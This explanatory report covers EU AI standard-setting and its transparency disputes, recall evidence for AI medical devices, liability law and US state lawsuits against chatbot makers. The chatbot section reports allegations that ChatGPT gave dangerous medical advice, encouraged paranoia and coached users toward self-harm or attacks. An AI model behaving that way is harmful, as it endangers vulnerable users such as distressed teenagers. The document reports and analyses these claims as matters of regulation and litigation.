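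Companies have far more people on the committee than civil society does. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the 143 members it examined came from companies or consultancies, and about one in ten from civil society. The count doesn't show who wrote which clause, and many of the people who know how to test neural networks work for companies. But committee work takes years, and a company that expects to use the standard has more reason to pay for that work than a consumer group with a handful of staff.

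A working group normally drafts the text. National bodies then open it to comments from anyone in their country and vote on the final version. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the AI standards. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public comment stage ends in approval, the committee can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

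The working groups still see each draft, and the public can still comment. But a consumer group that finds a serious gap at that stage may have to wait for the second edition to see it fixed, while makers already have a presumption of conformity under the first.

### Private rules with legal effect

The width of the cylinder used to test toys for small parts is mostly a technical question. Standards for AI also involve questions of rights, such as how much a program's error rates may differ between groups of applicants. Critics object that private organisations settle these questions, in meetings that the public can't follow.

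Corporate Europe Observatory took this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that the work is "dominated by a few large companies" and that the Commission should publish the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. In a 2016 case about stone fill that had damaged a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The group thinks the people who write these standards should therefore work as openly as lawmakers.

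The European Commission answered that standardisation is a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", and that its own task is to check the result. Seven of its officials observe the committee's work but do not take part in the drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Even after a reference to a standard appears in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

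This is a real check on the content, and the cybersecurity draft had to be rewritten because of it. It does less to address concerns about openness. The European Commission (2025) told the group that the committee's members can see the membership list and the minutes, but that personal data and copyright rules prevent wider publication. Anyone who wants to read them can apply to join through a national body. Yet when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission's digital department, which was supervising the committee, replied that it held no documents showing them.

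Defenders of the system also point to speed and technical knowledge. Speed is a poor argument, since the request of May 2023 had produced one standard by October 2026. Technical knowledge is a better argument, because the Commission would need many of the same experts to write common specifications, and according to ETUC it blamed the delays largely on a shortage of experts. Neither argument justifies keeping the members' employers secret. A list of employers without the members' names would avoid most of the privacy problem and take little time to produce.

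The public already has a right to read the finished standards. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for four standards, three on toy safety and one on detecting nickel released from coated items. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court found an overriding public interest in access, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people need to know what the law requires of a product.

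The ruling was about a request to the Commission, and national bodies still sell their editions of the standards. DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for the German version of EN 18286. That is a small expense for the maker of a high-risk system, though the maker may need half a dozen more standards. A rejected applicant who wants to know what the maker had to do would probably be better off asking the Commission for access than buying the standards.

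Access to the drafting is still in dispute. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked, among other things, whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with common specifications. Anjinho (2026) then sought a meeting to ask whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

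On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the European Commission to make sure that the organisations that write the AI standards develop them more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to act. Most of the standards are still in development, so any change would have to come soon to affect their first editions.

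## Do these checks protect the people who use the products?

Ideally, researchers would compare similar AI products sold with and without an assessment, and count the people harmed in each group. Nobody has done this, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started. The best evidence comes from AI medical devices in the United States. The FDA authorised all of them, but their makers had tested some far more thoroughly than others.

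### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most of these devices came through 510(k) clearance, which usually doesn't require a new trial with patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked FDA recall records for 950 AI devices and found that makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Devices without reported clinical validation (a test on existing patient data or in a trial) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of company, year of clearance and medical field. Because recalls were rare, their risk of a recall was also roughly 2.8 times as high.

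The 60 devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance. Only about 3.4% of all devices had a recall that early. The 43% figure may also overstate how typical early failure is, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices from the same FDA list:

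| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw odds ratio between the first two rows is 3.2, close to the other team's figure. But the gap shrinks once the team adjusts for more than 30 other factors. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, their model gives a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if there was a clinical study and 4.9% if there wasn't. The uncertainty around each figure is about ten times as large as the gap, so the studies may make no difference.

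The two teams probably disagree because Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device includes hardware and Lee and colleagues did not. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, such as scanners, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. If makers of scanners publish fewer clinical studies, some recalls that Lee and colleagues link to missing studies may be due to broken hardware.

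Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, however. Their model adjusts for problems that people reported after sale. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead to recalls, then holding the faults constant hides part of the effect of poor testing. Their statistical method also shrinks weak effects towards zero. The true effect could well lie between the two estimates, but 43 recalled devices are too few to estimate it precisely. The second study also hardly confirms the first independently, since most of the devices are presumably the same.

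The studies also report different main problems, but their figures are compatible. Among the 43 recalled devices Ren and colleagues examined, the most common kind of reported problem, found in 12, was that people used the device differently from how the maker expected. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that makers gave "use error" as the cause of only two of 162 recalls, and software design as the cause of 68. A device can have reports of misuse and be recalled for some other reason. And if a confusing screen leads a nurse to select the wrong patient, the nurse may report a usage problem while the maker records a design fault.

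### What a recall measures

Under American rules, in a recall a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces. The correction can be a software patch, so a recall doesn't necessarily mean anyone was hurt or the device left the market.

A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a device that few people use can perform badly for years without being recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more doctors can find the faults.

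The number of safety notices also depends on reporting habits. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier studies, describes an analysis of British data in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while official alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so much of the rise probably reflects changes in reporting.

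Recall rates can make stricter assessment look harmful. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The obvious reason is that the FDA reserves this route for the most dangerous devices. The comparison between AI devices with and without clinical studies could be similarly biased in either direction, because makers don't choose at random which devices to study.

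Regulators do not always know in advance which devices are dangerous. The journal article *Medical Device Regulation* cites a finding that 78% of the devices in high-risk American recalls over five years had not been classed as high-risk at approval, or had needed no review at all. The figure exaggerates how badly the classes work, because most devices are in those lower classes. It is still a reason for concern about the AI Act, which lets a provider decide that its own system poses no significant risk.

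### Devices tested on patients' health

Trials that follow patients' health would be better evidence than recalls, but they are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 devices to a registered trial. Of those trials, 28 measured accuracy or something similar, three measured matters such as workflow, and three measured effects on patients, such as deaths or serious illness.

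Three is a minimum, because the team found registered trials through links in the FDA's device summaries and could have missed a trial that a summary doesn't mention. Not every device needs such a trial. If software only measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with those of experts may be enough.

Accuracy is a weaker substitute when the software influences treatment. Abulibdeh and colleagues mention the Epic Sepsis Model, which American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one evaluation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A doctor who hears no alarm has no particular reason to suspect the software, so such failures are unlikely to lead to complaints. A trial that compared deaths with and without the software could reveal them.

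Companies have little reason to run such trials. Investors reward a start-up for FDA clearance, and insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps patients. A company that pays for a trial also risks having it fail.

### Europe and America

Before the EU tightened its law on medical devices in 2017, many new devices reached patients in Europe first, because notified bodies asked for less clinical evidence than the FDA did. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU had approved between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjustment, devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the hazard of a safety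 alert or recall (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

The 232 include 103 devices that the FDA had not approved by the end of the study, and some of these may never have been good enough to submit. The adjustment allows for this, but it can't cover every difference between the groups. *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), a press release about the study on Medical Xpress, gives the researchers' explanation that devices introduced earlier in their development carry more risk. A device that reaches the US three years later may have had its faults fixed after European patients encountered them.

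Both groups in this comparison had an outside assessor, so it provides no data on makers who assess themselves, although it is often cited as evidence for outside assessment. The groups differed in how much evidence the assessor required and in whether the assessor was a public agency or a private body that the maker had hired. For AI products, the comparison therefore supports strict evidence requirements more than it supports any particular kind of assessor.

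Outsiders also found it hard to check the European decisions. In the British analysis, researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for information, including the clinical data behind their approval, and four provided it. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an email explaining that a notified body works on behalf of the manufacturer and "sees the clinical data as being commercially sensitive".

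### The PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. It had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, to audit its quality system. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

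Elisabeth Schmitt had her breast implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because the manufacturer, PIP, was insolvent (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits or examine devices, and could rely on the manufacturer's data (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, 2017). The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients can claim damages from them (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017). French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV Rheinland.

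An audit can catch carelessness, but it is a poor way to detect dishonesty in a company that prepares for the visit. A laboratory could have exposed PIP by buying one implant and analysing the filling. European device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

A dishonest AI company could similarly submit test results from one model and sell a cheaper one. An assessor who only reads the technical file wouldn't notice, but might if they obtained the product as a customer and repeated some of the tests. Self-assessment gives even less protection against fraud, since nobody outside the company looks at the file before sale.

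### The case for lighter rules

Strict assessment also harms people when it keeps good products from them. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) compared ten kinds of heart treatment and found that devices reached the American market three to seven years after the European market.

Suppose ten new devices are ready for sale, and a trial of all ten would take three years. Nine would each save 50 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 300 people a year. If all ten go on sale at once, the good ones save 1,350 lives during those three years and the bad one kills 900 people, so waiting for the trial would lead to 450 more deaths overall. If two of the ten are bad, the good ones save 1,200 lives and the bad ones kill 1,800 people, so waiting would save 600 lives. Nobody knows how many devices are bad before the trial.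 If doctors identified the two bad devices after one year and stopped using them, those devices would kill 600 people instead of 1,800, and releasing all ten at once would again save more lives than waiting.

The argument for lighter rules is therefore strongest where faults show up quickly after sale, as a driverless taxi's crashes do, and weaker where they can go unnoticed, as when software misses a tumour.

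Early approval also helps patients less if doctors don't trust it. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* quotes a researcher from the European comparison, who says European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending new devices. If they do wait, European patients lose some of the benefit of fast approval but gain from evidence produced under the stricter American rules.

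Cost and delay are further objections. A trial that a large manufacturer can easily afford may bankrupt a start-up, and the software may be out of date by the time the results arrive. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest letting a device onto the market for a limited time and withdrawing its clearance unless the maker supplies further evidence. This would suit AI products well, provided the authority does withdraw clearance when a maker fails to supply that evidence.

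### Watching products after sale

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the CV-ranking program could be one. But a rejected applicant can't see how the program treated everyone else, so probably only the employer or the provider could discover the discrimination.

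The FDA has collected reports about medical devices for decades, and European regulators publish makers' safety notices. Ren and colleagues searched both sources. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both, makers had recalled eight. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices, about half, appeared in neither. Some notices and recalls may also match only because a maker announced the same fault through a recall in America and a safety notice in Europe.

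Recalls can also be slow. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues studied, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

*From Registry to Reality* describes how authorities increasingly rely on registries for implants and other high-risk devices. A registry records which patients received which device and how they fared, so it can reveal a problem that no individual doctor would notice. A registry for the skin-lesion software could record each result and any later melanoma diagnosis, which would reveal missed cases that complaints don't.

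### Who pays for the damage

If these checks fail, the injured person can claim compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free software that people share outside any business is exempt.

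The injured person needs to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Proving a defect in a neural network would be hopeless for most patients, so the directive helps them. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect in these cases, unless the maker proves otherwise:

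- The maker fails to hand over the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty, for instance because the technology is so complex, and shows that a defect is likely.

The European Union (2024) adds in its introduction to the directive that a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works in order to show that the difficulty is excessive.

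A maker who breaks a safety rule is therefore presumed to have sold a defective product, but there is no opposite presumption for a maker who follows the rules:

| The maker's argument | Does it excuse the maker? |
|---|---|
| The product follows a harmonised standard | No, but the court considers safety requirements when it judges the defect |
| The instructions warned of the danger | Not if the product is otherwise defective |
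| The fault came from an update after sale | No, if the maker controlled the update |
| The law itself required the defective feature | Yes |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Yes, unless national law removes this defence |

The last defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, even if the maker lacked it. If a verification tool that anyone could have used finds the fault in an hour, the maker can hardly argue that the fault was undiscoverable. A proof could help a maker rebut a claim, but only about the property it covers. A braking command that provably follows a bad specification is still a defect if people are entitled to expect better braking.

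The skin-lesion software described earlier finds 90% of melanomas. If it misses one and the patient dies, her family could claim compensation. But the software worked as well as its maker had promised, and it may still be better than a family doctor. The court would have to decide whether 90% is the safety the public is entitled to expect, a question the AI Act leaves open.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws. It also doesn't list notified bodies among those who must pay. If another maker goes bankrupt as PIP did, injured people may again have to sue the certifier under national law, or hope for a public compensation scheme.

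### Chatbots

An ordinary chatbot can go on sale in the EU or the United States without a conformity assessment, so a user who is harmed has to rely on the courts.

In 2026, American states began to use those courts. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida then filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June, alleging that the company had hidden serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints.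 California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Texas has also sued.

The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or attack others. They also say OpenAI misled people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states still have to prove these allegations.

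Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry instead of for one company. In August, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

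No law specified which tests OpenAI had to run before release, so the courts may have to decide afterwards what testing would have been adequate. A required assessment would have given both sides a standard for judging the company. But it might not have prevented the harm, because a tester would have had to imitate a distressed teenager over weeks of conversation, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

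Lawsuits can change products, but slowly. States sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, and in August 2026 the company agreed to stronger safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement.

In Europe, the new directive leaves it unclear whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as a defect, because it treats AI systems as products but does not treat information as one. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product for telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI made a related argument when Florida investigated whether ChatGPT had helped a gunman, saying that the chatbot had given only factual answers available from public sources, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). But unlike a newspaper, a chatbot writes its answer for one person and can take into account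 what that person has just said.
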